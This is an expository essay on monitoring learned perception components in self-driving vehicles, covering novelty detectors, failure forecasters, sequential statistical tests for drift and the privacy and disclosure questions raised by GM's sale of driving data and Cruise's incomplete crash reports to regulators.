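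Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, qualify the result in another way. Uniform learnability requires, roughly, that the same number of training examples be enough for every case. If the number can vary from case to case, which is called non-uniform learnability, several of the negative results become positive. Allowing this variation doesn't help with the two cities, where no number of familiar examples would be enough.

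These theorems mean that a company can't credibly claim to detect novelty in general, though they don't show that novelty detection fails in practice. The company has to say which kinds of novelty its detector covers, and why it expects those kinds and not others. The theorems also don't favour monitors that predict errors, because a monitor trained on only some of a network's errors could have the same problem.

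### Monitors that forecast danger

Engineers who want to predict failure can train a monitor on failures. They then have to decide what counts as a failure, since not every perception error is dangerous. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance.

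Their monitor ignores whether the network is right and forecasts how close the whole system is to breaking a safety requirement. In their main case, a small neural network steers a taxiing aircraft, which must stay within 5 metres of the runway's centreline. The safety measure is

y = |d| − 5,

where d is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, so the aircraft breaks the requirement when y reaches zero. The monitor receives the recent values of y, the network's recent outputs, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, which matters when another company supplies the network.

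For each of the next three seconds, the monitor forecasts a range of possible values of y with their probabilities. It can raise an alarm when the middle of the range reaches zero. A more cautious version raises an alarm when the 99.5% quantile, the value y has a 99.5% chance of staying below, reaches zero. If the middle of the range is −1.5 but the 99.5% quantile is 0.2, only the cautious version raises an alarm.

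The team simulated 1,996 taxiing runs and also used an existing set of simulated lane-keeping drives. The best of the four forecasting models gave these results with the cautious setting:

| Requirement | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | Almost 100% | 92% |
| Aircraft's heading within 5° of the centreline | 93% | 31% |
| Car within 5 m of its centreline | 98.5% | 60.5% |

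For the heading requirement, using the cautious forecast instead of the middle one cut missed violations from about 870 to 150 but raised false alarms from about 340 to 4,800. Forecasts 12 seconds ahead were generally less accurate than those 3 seconds ahead. The best model took about 2 milliseconds per forecast, which is fast enough for many control systems, but the team measured this on a data-centre processor.

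The near-perfect result in the first row calls for some caution. Sharifi and colleagues trained the monitor on the earlier part of each run and tested it on the last fifth of the same run, so it was not tested on a completely new run. The weather also stayed constant within each run. In many runs, the aircraft settled on an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one. After that, it is easy to forecast that the violation will continue, and the score combines those forecasts with the more useful ones made before the aircraft crossed the limit. The team compared only neural forecasters, so the results don't show how much they improve on a plain extrapolation from the aircraft's position and speed.

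### Training on damaged images

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, create the failures themselves. They began with a network that reads speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy and 4,110 test images of signs, and then:

1. They added haze and blur at five levels each, which gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images.
2. They measured the network's accuracy on each combination.
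3. They labelled a combination "normal operation" if accuracy was at least 70%, "reduced speed" if it was between 40% and 70%, and "stop" if it was lower.
4. They trained a second network to assign the right label to a single image.

This monitor labeled 92% of test images correctly. Since 15 of the 25 combinations counted as normal, a monitor that always chose "normal operation" would have scored 60%.

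All images taken in the same conditions get the same label. If the network reads 75% of the signs correctly at some level of haze, every image at that level is labeled "normal operation", including the quarter that it misreads. The monitor learns to estimate how reliable the network is in the current conditions. This estimate is more informative than a measure of novelty because harmless changes don't raise an alarm, but it can't identify which signs the network misreads.

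The test was also easy. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so nearly every test image showed a sign that was also in the training set, but with a different amount of haze or blur. Dario and colleagues avoided this problem when training their runway network by putting all the images of each runway in either the training data or the validation data.

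A supporter of novelty detection would object that both monitors learn only from failures that somebody has already seen or simulated. The experiments don't answer this objection, because the sign monitor was tested on the same two kinds of damage it was trained on, and the taxiing monitor was tested on later parts of runs whose earlier parts were in its training data. The runway results are a reason for concern, because one monitor's performance varied enormously between kinds of corruption. Engineers can search for more failures in simulation, as Torfah and colleagues did for TaxiNet, but they can find only failures that the simulator can represent.

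### When a right answer is not enough

Supporters of novelty detection can argue that it was never meant only to predict errors, which is a stronger reply than defending its hit rate. Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers make safety claims about a stated operating context and can't assume that the guarantees hold outside it. The evidence for safety therefore no longer applies when an input is unfamiliar, even if the output turns out to be right.

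In the example at the start, the network read 400 of the 500 unfamiliar images correctly, but the engineers could know this only once the images had been labelled. Before then, they had test results showing 99% accuracy on familiar images but no comparable results for unfamiliar ones, where the error rate could have been 2% or 90%. An inspector who has approved a bridge for 10-tonne lorries would turn away a 40-tonne one without similar evidence, though it might well have crossed safely.

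A monitor that checks only the input also has a practical advantage, because it can stay in place as long as the training data stay the same. Guérin and colleagues note that the ideal error monitor changes with every new version of the network, since a different network has a different scope.

But this reply depends on a definition of "unfamiliar", which is hard to give. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in three steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images themselves don't show at which step they became unfamiliar. In a strict geometric sense, almost every new photograph lies outside the range of the training images, so we have to decide which differences count. The natural way to decide is to find out where accuracy drops, which still requires measuring errors.

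The reply also doesn't address the 95 familiar images that the network misread. At most, the argument supports using a novelty detector alongside an error monitor where the fallback is safe enough to justify 400 unnecessary interventions.

### An experiment that could decide

Most of these studies score monitors on individual images, and none tests both kinds of monitor on the same task in a moving vehicle. A fairer comparison would use the same vehicle, perception network and fallback for both. One team would build a monitor to detect novelty and another would build one to predict failure, with the same data and computing power. Both teams would set their thresholds so that the fallback took over equally often in ordinary driving, say once every 100 kilometres. A third monitor would trigger the fallback at random at the same rate.

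Once the thresholds were fixed, an independent group would choose conditions that neither team had seen, such as low sun on a wet road or a new type of vehicle, and mix them with ordinary driving in realistic proportions. The score would be the number of broken safety requirements, including any caused by the fallback. The test could start in simulation and continue on a closed track.

If the failure predictor prevented more harm than the novelty detector even in the withheld conditions, there would be little practical reason to prefer detecting novelty. If it did better only in familiar conditions, the objection that it is limited to failures already seen would be right, and there would be a strong case for running both monitors.

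The contest wouldn't fully test the claim that a right answer on unfamiliar input is weak evidence. To test it, the researchers could take the unfamiliar images that the network read correctly, retrain the network several times from different random starting points, and count how often the answers changed, then do the same for familiar images. If the correct answers on unfamiliar images changed much more often, many of them were probably luck, and a supervisor would have good reason to reject them. If they were just as stable, rejecting the 400 readings would look much harder to justify.

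## How soon can a departure be told from chance?

Most of the winning monitor's alarms would still be false if real departures were rare enough, as in the earlier example of misread scenes. Suppose a better monitor judges a taxi's driving in short windows, and only one window in 100,000 contains a real departure. The monitor catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other windows. In 10 million windows, it catches 99 of the 100 departures but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

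The general formula is

P(real | alarm) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of windows that contain a departure, s is the share of departures that the monitor catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. In words, it divides the real alarms by all the alarms. Catching every departure would add only one real alarm in this example. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would make about half of the alarms real.

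### What a second check adds

An operator could choose to act only when a second monitor also raises an alarm. If the second has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. About 91% of the remaining alarms are then real, but the operator misses one more departure.

Independence is a strong assumption. Two networks trained on the same drives will share the gaps in that data, so if the drives include little low sun, both may raise false alarms whenever the sun is low. If the second monitor repeats 5% of the first's false alarms instead of 0.1%, 500 false alarms remain, and only about one alarm in six is real. If it repeats half of them, only one alarm in 52 is real.

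The second monitor could still have an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1% in all of these cases, so testing each monitor separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Engineers have to measure how often the two are wrong at the same time. A check that uses a different sensor is more likely to be independent, though heavy rain can degrade both a camera and a LiDAR.

### What a clean record proves

A long record without any harm shows less than it seems to. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when

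np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has had no departures in n cases, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its true departure rate is at most about 3/n. They call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a record with no departures would occur less than 5% of the time. For example, a fleet that has met 1,000 stopped school buses without passing any probably passes fewer than 3 in every 1,000.

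In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover it.

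A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires nearly 100 deaths. Injuries are much more common, so 56.7 million miles were enough for firm conclusions about some of them in the peer-reviewed study of Waymo's crashes.

The rule of three also assumes a constant rate, which a software update may change. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, and gets new driving software every six weeks. Each version covers 12 million miles. If nobody dies, those miles alone only show that the death rate is below about 25 per 100 million miles, a limit 23 times the human rate.

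A company can reply that most updates change very little, so the earlier miles should still count. That argument is reasonable for a corrected street name but much weaker for a new prediction method like the one behind Waymo's school-bus fault. Deciding how much weight to give the earlier miles requires an engineering argument about what the update could affect, not just the mileage.

### How long a higher rate can go unnoticed

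After an update, an operator will want to know quickly if some event has become more common. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score for this purpose. Suppose a fleet normally has one hard-braking event per million miles and the operator wants to detect a doubling. After every million miles, the operator updates the score S using the number of events x:

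Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ ln 2 − 1).

Each event adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score because events are twice as likely at the doubled rate. Each million miles subtracts 1, the average number of extra events the doubled rate would produce. The score can't fall below zero, so a long good record can't hide a later problem.

At the normal rate the sum inside the brackets loses 0.31 per million miles on average, so the score stays near zero. At the doubled rate it gains 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386. If the operator raises an alarm when the score reaches ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, false alarms will come on average no more than once per thousand million miles. The doubling will then take about

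6.9 / 0.386 ≈ 18 million miles

to detect. By that point the fleet will have had about 36 events instead of the usual 18. At two million miles a week, that takes nine weeks.

This is a first-order approximation. It ignores the amount by which the score overshoots the threshold and the effect of resetting it at zero, and the delay in any one case may be much shorter or longer. But it does show how strongly the delay depends on the size of the change. With the test tuned to each new rate and the same tolerance for false alarms, the delays are:

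| New rate per million miles | Approximate miles to detect |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 370 million |
| 2 | 18 million |
| 5 | 1.7 million |

Tolerating more false alarms helps much less. If the operator accepted one false alarm every 100 million miles, or about one a year for this fleet, detecting the doubling would still take about 12 million miles.

The calculation requires knowing the normal rate and choosing a new rate to look for. Nobody can specify such probabilities for camera images. In his emergency-braking simulation, Koutsoukos therefore computes a similar running score from a measure of how unfamiliar recent images are. He sets the alarm threshold from test data, so the false-alarm rate is only as reliable as those data.

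### Tests that allow continuous checking

A CUSUM test limits the average rate of false alarms, but it will eventually raise one if it runs long enough. An operator who would withdraw a whole fleet after an alarm may want a stricter guarantee that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Ordinary statistical tests don't provide this, because each is designed for one look at the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated series of events with a known probability of 60% and used a standard method to compute a lower bound on that probability. When they checked each series once, the bound was wrong 10% of the time, as intended. When they checked repeatedly as data arrived, the share of series in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

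An engineer could divide the allowed error among the checks, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. But the tenth check would then get less than a thousandth of the total, so it would need very strong evidence to raise an alarm.

A test martingale avoids this by treating evidence as winnings in a fair game. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each new p-value, the measure of unfamiliarity that the second view uses for a single input. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects unusually small ones can multiply the current wealth by

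1 − (p − 0.5)

each time. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is exactly 1 while conditions are normal, so the gambler can't expect to make money. Twelve p-values of 0.02 in a row would turn 1 unit into about 110.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality,

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

If the chance of ever reaching 100 units were more than 1%, the gambler could stop there and have, on average, more than the 1 unit they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however often anyone checks the score.

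The game is fair only if the p-values are uniform and independent when nothing is wrong. Successive camera frames break that assumption, as the second view's supporters acknowledge. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in systems that monitor their own forecasts, where successive errors are related and adapting the model can strengthen the relation. In such cases the 1% is no longer guaranteed.

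The gambler also has to bet on the right kind of change. Suppose a fault makes a sensor's readings vary more widely in both directions. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) shows that a bet on whether scores have generally risen or fallen gains nothing on average, because the high and low readings cancel out. A bet on how far scores lie from the middle can detect the change. Splitting the starting unit equally between the two bets gives up little, since the total is always at least half of what the better bet alone would have earned.

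Some changes do not show up in the p-values. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change that leaves the p-values uniform, even though the scoring method uses full knowledge of the original data. No betting strategy based on those p-values can detect the change. An operator who relies on these tests should therefore run them on several scores.

### Waiting for harm instead of change

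A martingale that detects unfamiliar input will raise an alarm even if the system is coping well. Podkopaev and Ramdas track errors instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose how large an increase in the error rate to tolerate.
2. Use labelled examples from normal conditions to calculate an upper bound on the normal error rate.
3. As labelled examples arrive from operation, keep updating a lower bound on the average error rate so far. This bound has to be valid at every moment, not just at one chosen in advance.
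4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerated increase.

If each bound has at most a 0.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The method doesn't require conditions to stay constant after the change.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerated increase of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only geometric displacements, such as moving the digits, were consistently harmful, although they looked the mildest to a person. In a second test, they added three levels of fog to photographs. The system gave each photograph a set of possible labels, and they considered the fog harmful if the set missed the right label 5 percentage points more often. Only the thickest fog consistently exceeded that threshold.

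An average over the whole record can hide a recent deterioration. Suppose a network misreads 5% of its first 10,000 images and 25% after that, and the alarm line is 15%. The average reaches 15% only after another 10,000 images, and the lower bound takes longer. Starting a new test at every moment solves this, but the guarantee becomes weaker, limiting only how often false alarms occur on average. It also requires more computing as the record grows.

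### Adjusting for harmless changes

Prinster and colleagues instead adjust the martingale for harmless changes in the mix of inputs. Suppose 200 of a taxi's 1,000 calibration drives were at night, but half of its current drives are. Each night calibration drive should now count 2.5 times and each day one 0.625 times. If 80 night and 20 day calibration drives had larger errors than the current drive, the current drive's ordinary p-value would be about 0.10. Its weighted p-value would be about 0.21, because most of the larger errors were on night drives, which now count more.

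The WATCH system runs two martingales. One monitors only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the system starts estimating the weights. The other uses weighted p-values based on the model's errors. If both raise alarms, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for weighting to help. If only the second does, the relation between inputs and right answers has probably changed.

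In a test on medical-spending data, the researchers introduced a harmless change after 500 cases. The ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted martingale did not. On photographs with increasing brightness, the weighted martingale raised an alarm only at the most severe level.

They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and answers, averaged over 200 runs. The first two columns of results are for methods that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the last two are for methods that allow one false alarm every 20,000 cases on average.

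| Data | Weighted martingale, strict limit | Error tracking, strict limit | Weighted martingale, average limit | Error tracking, average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was more than three times as fast under the strict limit. Under the average limit, the two methods were almost equal on the bicycle data, so the advantage depends largely on which guarantee an operator wants. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the paper's main theorem, which had left out a condition needed for the p-values to be independent. They say the condition holds in the setting they tested and that the experiments are unaffected.

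Weighting fails when the calibration data contain few examples like the new inputs. If 10 of the 1,000 calibration drives were in snow and half of the current drives are, each snowy calibration drive has to count 50 times. The effective sample size, usually measured as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, then drops from 1,000 to about 40. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) links a smaller effective sample to more variable estimates. If the calibration data contained no snowy drives, weighting could not correct for their absence.

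An operator can test the weights before relying on them. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) proposes a continuous test that confirms when the remaining mismatch is small enough. Unlike in a usual test, a lack of evidence counts against the correction. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026), which deals with changes in how often each answer is the right one, warns that its test may accept a correction in the right direction but of the wrong size.

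### When the right answers arrive late

Neither error tracking nor WATCH can work without the right answers. A taxi's wrong prediction of a car's movement may become apparent within seconds, but someone may have to review the video to establish that the taxi misread a sign. If the review takes three weeks, the alarm will take at least that long, however efficient the test.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few reviewed cases with many unreviewed ones. A second model supplies provisional answers for all of them, and the reviewed cases show how far those answers bias the estimate. In its simplest form, the calculation is

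estimated error rate = A + (B − C),

where A is the error rate on unreviewed cases according to the provisional answers, B is the true error rate on reviewed cases, and C is the error rate on reviewed cases according to the provisional answers.

Suppose that, going by the provisional answers, a network misread 4% of 10,000 unreviewed images and 5% of 200 reviewed ones, but the true figure for the reviewed images is 7%. The estimate is 4 + (7 − 5) = 6%. It is correct on average even if the second model is poor, though a poor model won't make it more precise. Zhang and colleagues can also give the provisional answers less weight when they aren't helping. They use these estimates in the same kind of test as Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same limit on false alarms.

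This works only if the reviewed cases represent the rest. Reviewing only crashes and complaints would distort the correction, so an operator also has to choose some ordinary driving at random and pay people to check it. Other methods do without true answers, but Zhang and colleagues note that these rely on assumptions about the model that are difficult to verify. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) similarly concludes that a labeled audit must detect what no unlabeled diagnostic can.

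### Drift that becomes the new normal

The slowest departures may never raise an alarm if the monitor keeps updating its baseline. Suppose an operator compares each month's rate of hard braking with the average of the previous three months, and the rate rises by 2% a month. The rate will double in about three years but never be more than about 4% above the recent average. By the earlier formula, a fleet with one event per million miles would need to drive almost nine billion miles to detect a 4% rise.

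The original conformal martingales have this weakness because they add each new score to the set they use for comparison. As scores from after a change accumulate in the set, later ones look less unusual. Kuang and Xia note that the effect is worst when the change comes early, before the set contains much normal data.

Comparing every score with a fixed reference set prevents this, but it creates two difficulties. First, the p-values are no longer independent, since any peculiarity of the reference set affects all of them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which uses a fixed set of 500 scores, therefore describes its false-alarm limits as nominal. Kuang and Xia solve this problem by calculating exactly how likely each rank is, given the earlier ranks. Second, a small reference set gives only a rough picture of normal conditions, and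 more data from operation can't improve it. Kuang and Xia prove that the size of the reference set limits the detection power of any method that makes no assumptions about the data.

The other difficulty is that a gambler who keeps betting through a long normal period may lose most of their money before anything goes wrong. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured this effect in an earlier fixed-reference method. Its median delay in detecting a change was 24 observations when the change came at the start, but 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations.

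To solve this, the researchers divide the starting unit among a series of gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time. Whenever the change comes, one of them is just starting and has lost nothing. Later gamblers get smaller shares, so they must multiply their money by more to trigger an alarm, but this adds only a delay proportional to the logarithm of the waiting time. When the researchers corrupted a stream of photographs after 8,000 clean ones, the new method had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. It was also faster in simulations of gradual drift after a long normal period, although the proof covers only a single, lasting change.

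Liu and colleagues prove that some slowing is unavoidable if a monitor has to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Such a monitor needs more evidence as time passes, even if its designers know exactly what normal and faulty data look like. A CUSUM test doesn't slow down in this way, because its designers accept that it will eventually raise a false alarm. It is often the better choice for a fleet that runs for years, provided that a false alarm leads to an investigation and not an immediate shutdown.

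A fixed reference will also go out of date as cities change their roads and buses, and will then cause alarms about harmless differences. An operator can keep a fixed reference to detect slow drift and a recent one to detect sudden changes. Before replacing the fixed reference, the operator should have people check a random sample of recent driving, because otherwise a fault that has developed slowly will become part of the new reference.

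## Who is watched, who sees the records and who answers for the result?

People who check a random sample of a self-driving taxi's trips also see where its passengers went, who was walking past and what the company's staff were doing. Every method of supervision works better with more such records. But most of the people in them didn't choose to be recorded, and the company being supervised usually owns the records and may not want outsiders to see them.

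### Purpose, minimisation and retention

The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Under its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021), most data from a connected car, even tyre pressure, count as personal if someone can link them to an individual.

Purpose limitation requires a company to state why it is collecting data and bars it from reusing them for an incompatible purpose. The EDPB is stricter about data that a company reads from a car with the user's consent. Any new purpose requires either fresh consent or a specific law. For example, a company that collects driving data for maintenance can't pass them to an insurer to build driver profiles unless the driver agrees.

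Under data minimisation, a company may collect only what the purpose requires. If a program only needs to detect that a car is moving, a gyroscope is enough and the company has no reason to record the car's location. This rule is hard to reconcile with supervision, because engineers often don't know what data they need until a fault appears. A company that had kept only collision data would have had no relevant records to search when its cars began passing school buses.

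Limits on how long the company can keep data affect whether it can detect slow drift. Europe's automatic emergency-call system, eCall, stores only a car's last three positions and continually deletes older ones, which leaves too few to detect slow drift. For crash research with volunteers, the EDPB considers it reasonable to keep technical data for five years after the study ends, which would be long enough to detect most slow drift.

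The rule on traffic offences seems to conflict most directly with supervision. The EDPB's *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), a summary of the guidelines, advises that data revealing a violation, such as crossing a white line, should generally stay inside the car under the driver's control. Supporters of the fourth view want to count these events. The guidelines do let crash researchers collect a car's exact speed, because the researchers aren't trying to prosecute anyone. The conflict is also smaller for a driverless taxi, which has no driver to incriminate, but the taxi's cameras still record human drivers, including any who pass the same school bus.

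The guidelines were written mainly for private cars. They leave cameras that film public places to national law and the monitoring of employees to labour law, so they don't settle two of the hardest questions about a taxi fleet. Passengers can read the terms and choose another taxi, but pedestrians can't opt out of being filmed by every car that passes. Staff also have little choice, because the fifth view requires companies to measure how well remote assistants and safety drivers do their jobs, which means recording them at work. Companies could make this fairer by using the recordings to improve safety and not to set pay.

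### How General Motors sold its drivers' records

In January 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, accused General Motors (GM) of selling data from millions of vehicles without drivers' informed consent. GM had encouraged buyers to sign up for its OnStar service and Smart Driver feature, often telling them that Smart Driver would help them assess their own driving. It collected some drivers' precise location every three seconds. It also recorded each instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving.

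According to the complaint, GM sold these records to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse coverage. One customer told GM that at sign-up "they said nothing about reporting it to a third party."

The FTC finalized its settlement with GM on 14 January 2026 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data*, 2026). The FTC banned GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also let customers request copies of their data and ask for its deletion, and must get explicit consent before collecting data from connected vehicles, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services.

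A safety supervisor would want to count near misses such as hard braking, but GM's drivers were harmed by how those counts were later used. Such misuse can also make the data worse, because drivers who expect a higher premium have a reason to turn off the recording. If the most aggressive drivers turn it off first, the remaining records will make the roads look safer than they are.

### What each safeguard gives up

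A company can protect the people in its records in several ways, and each makes some faults harder to find.

| Safeguard | What the supervisor loses |
|---|---|
| Processing data on board and sending only results | The chance to ask new questions about old events |
| Recording only when something triggers it | Faults that don't set off the trigger |
| Blurring faces and number plates | Details such as where a pedestrian was looking |
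| Restricting who has access | Independent checks, unless an outsider has access |

For insurance, the EDPB suggests that the car or an intermediary should turn driving data into a score, so that the insurer never receives the raw data. An insurer can set a price from this score, but it doesn't show a safety engineer why a taxi didn't stop. The score also depends on the car's own software, so it won't reflect any school bus that the software failed to recognise.

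Event-triggered recording has a similar weakness. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a fleet meets 40,000 stopped school buses a month and illegally passes 12. If none of the 12 violations involves a collision, a collision trigger will save none of them. If the company also kept a random 1% of all its driving, the sample would include about 400 of the encounters, but there is only about an 11% chance that it would include any of the violations. The random sample is better for checking whether the software is overlooking buses, so the company needs both the sample and a trigger designed for this fault.

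Blurring faces may not make people anonymous. Someone who leaves the same house at the same time every morning can be easy to identify even with their face blurred. If a company truly anonymises its data, EU privacy law no longer applies to that data, but replacing names with codes isn't enough, because someone can reverse it.

Restricting access preserves the most evidence. For crash studies that record speed, the EDPB suggests storing speed and location in separate databases with different encryption keys. Researchers could also delete the location after noting the type of road and whether it was day or night. Restricting access is probably the best approach for serious incidents, but it would have done little to stop GM from selling its own records. It works only if the company can be trusted with the data or somebody else controls access.

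### What Cruise told its regulators

GM also owned Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that had the opposite problem. It withheld important information from people who were entitled to it.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

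Cruise contacted three regulators the next day:

| Regulator | What Cruise told or showed it on 3 October | When it got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report, neither of which mentioned the dragging | 3 October |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Video that, according to the DMV, ended when the car first stopped | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that described only the first stop and the car's contact with remote assistance | 19 October |

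Cruise tried to show NHTSA video of the dragging during a call, but technical problems stopped that part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA received a copy of the video the same day. But its form asked for a written account of events before, during and after the crash, and Cruise left out the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company left it out again on 11 October and first included it on 3 November.

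The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, which a spokesperson identified to CalMatters (2023) as NHTSA. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, heard from the DMV on 11 October that a longer video existed, according to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which set out the allegations before any hearing. A member of the commission's staff said in a sworn statement to the commission that Cruise still didn't mention the dragging at a meeting on 18 October.

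On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits indefinitely. The same day, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of describing it themselves. The firm criticised Cruise's leadership but said its evidence didn't establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. That is hard to reconcile with Cruise's decision later that year to accept responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. SFist (2024) reported that California's regulators had rejected calls for an independent investigation.

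The financial penalties were small. Cruise offered the utilities commission $75,000 and eventually paid $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full account. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum. Cruise also paid NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million it reportedly paid the pedestrian. Losing its permits mattered far more. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and Newsday reports that it recalled all 950 of its cars. GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

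The consent order also required Cruise to report to NHTSA every 90 days for at least two years. The reports had to cover its miles in each postal area, important software changes, the safety metrics that would lead it to reduce its service, and known traffic violations, including those for which it got no ticket. Regulators could use this information to find faults before anyone was hurt, but Cruise had to report it only because it had already misled them about an injury.

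### Trade secrets and independent checks

A company has good reasons to keep some of its records private. Competitors could learn from its software or its planned routes, and raw video would expose passengers and passers-by. Full disclosure could also encourage companies to record less, so they would have less to explain later.

These reasons apply more to some records than to others. The number of times a fleet passed a stopped school bus reveals almost nothing about how its software works. The same is true of the number of requests for remote assistance, which companies refused to disclose to Senator Markey. Regulators could make such figures comparable by setting common definitions. It would be sensible to publish counts along with the miles or encounters behind them, give video and decision records to regulators in confidence, and require source code only when it is needed for an investigation.

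Current US rules give outsiders only limited access to crash records. When NHTSA publishes crash reports, companies have been able to ask it to withhold the written narrative as confidential business information. Cruise omitted from its narrative that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, data in a car's crash recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need the owner's consent or a court order to see them, although there are exceptions for federal safety investigations. This protects the driver of a private car, but when a company owns the taxi, it gives control of the data to the company under investigation, and an injured pedestrian might have to go to court to see them.

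Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, and to have that data shared with someone else. A manufacturer can refuse on grounds of trade secrecy only in exceptional cases, when disclosure would probably cause it serious economic damage. A "user" is typically someone who owns, leases or rents the product, so these rights help a car owner who wants an independent repair shop much more than a cyclist hit by a taxi.

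### One fine, two budgets

A supervisor that revises fines automatically also determines, in effect, whose behaviour will change. Dell'Anna and colleagues give each simulated driver a budget, the most the driver would pay to get what they prefer. Their "brave" drivers would pay to go fast or follow closely, while "cautious" ones prefer to drive slowly anyway.

Suppose two brave drivers want to exceed a limit of 50 km/h. One would pay up to €150 to do so and the other up to €60.

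| Fine | Driver with €150 budget | Driver with €60 budget |
|---|---|---|
| €50 | Speeds and pays | Speeds and pays |
| €100 | Speeds and pays | Slows down |
| €160 | Slows down | Slows down |

If the city can meet its objectives with half of these drivers speeding, a supervisor may settle on a fine of €100, the amount in Dell'Anna and colleagues' example of a speed norm. Its records will show that violations have fallen by half, but not that the whole reduction came from the driver with the smaller budget while the other paid the fine and kept speeding.

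The driver who pays more may not need the time more, because some drivers have more money than others. A nurse who is late for a shift may be unable to pay more than €60, while an executive spends €150 to save five minutes. A budget in the simulation combines how much a driver wants something with how much he or she can afford. If speeding also endangers other people, neither driver should be able to buy the right to do it.

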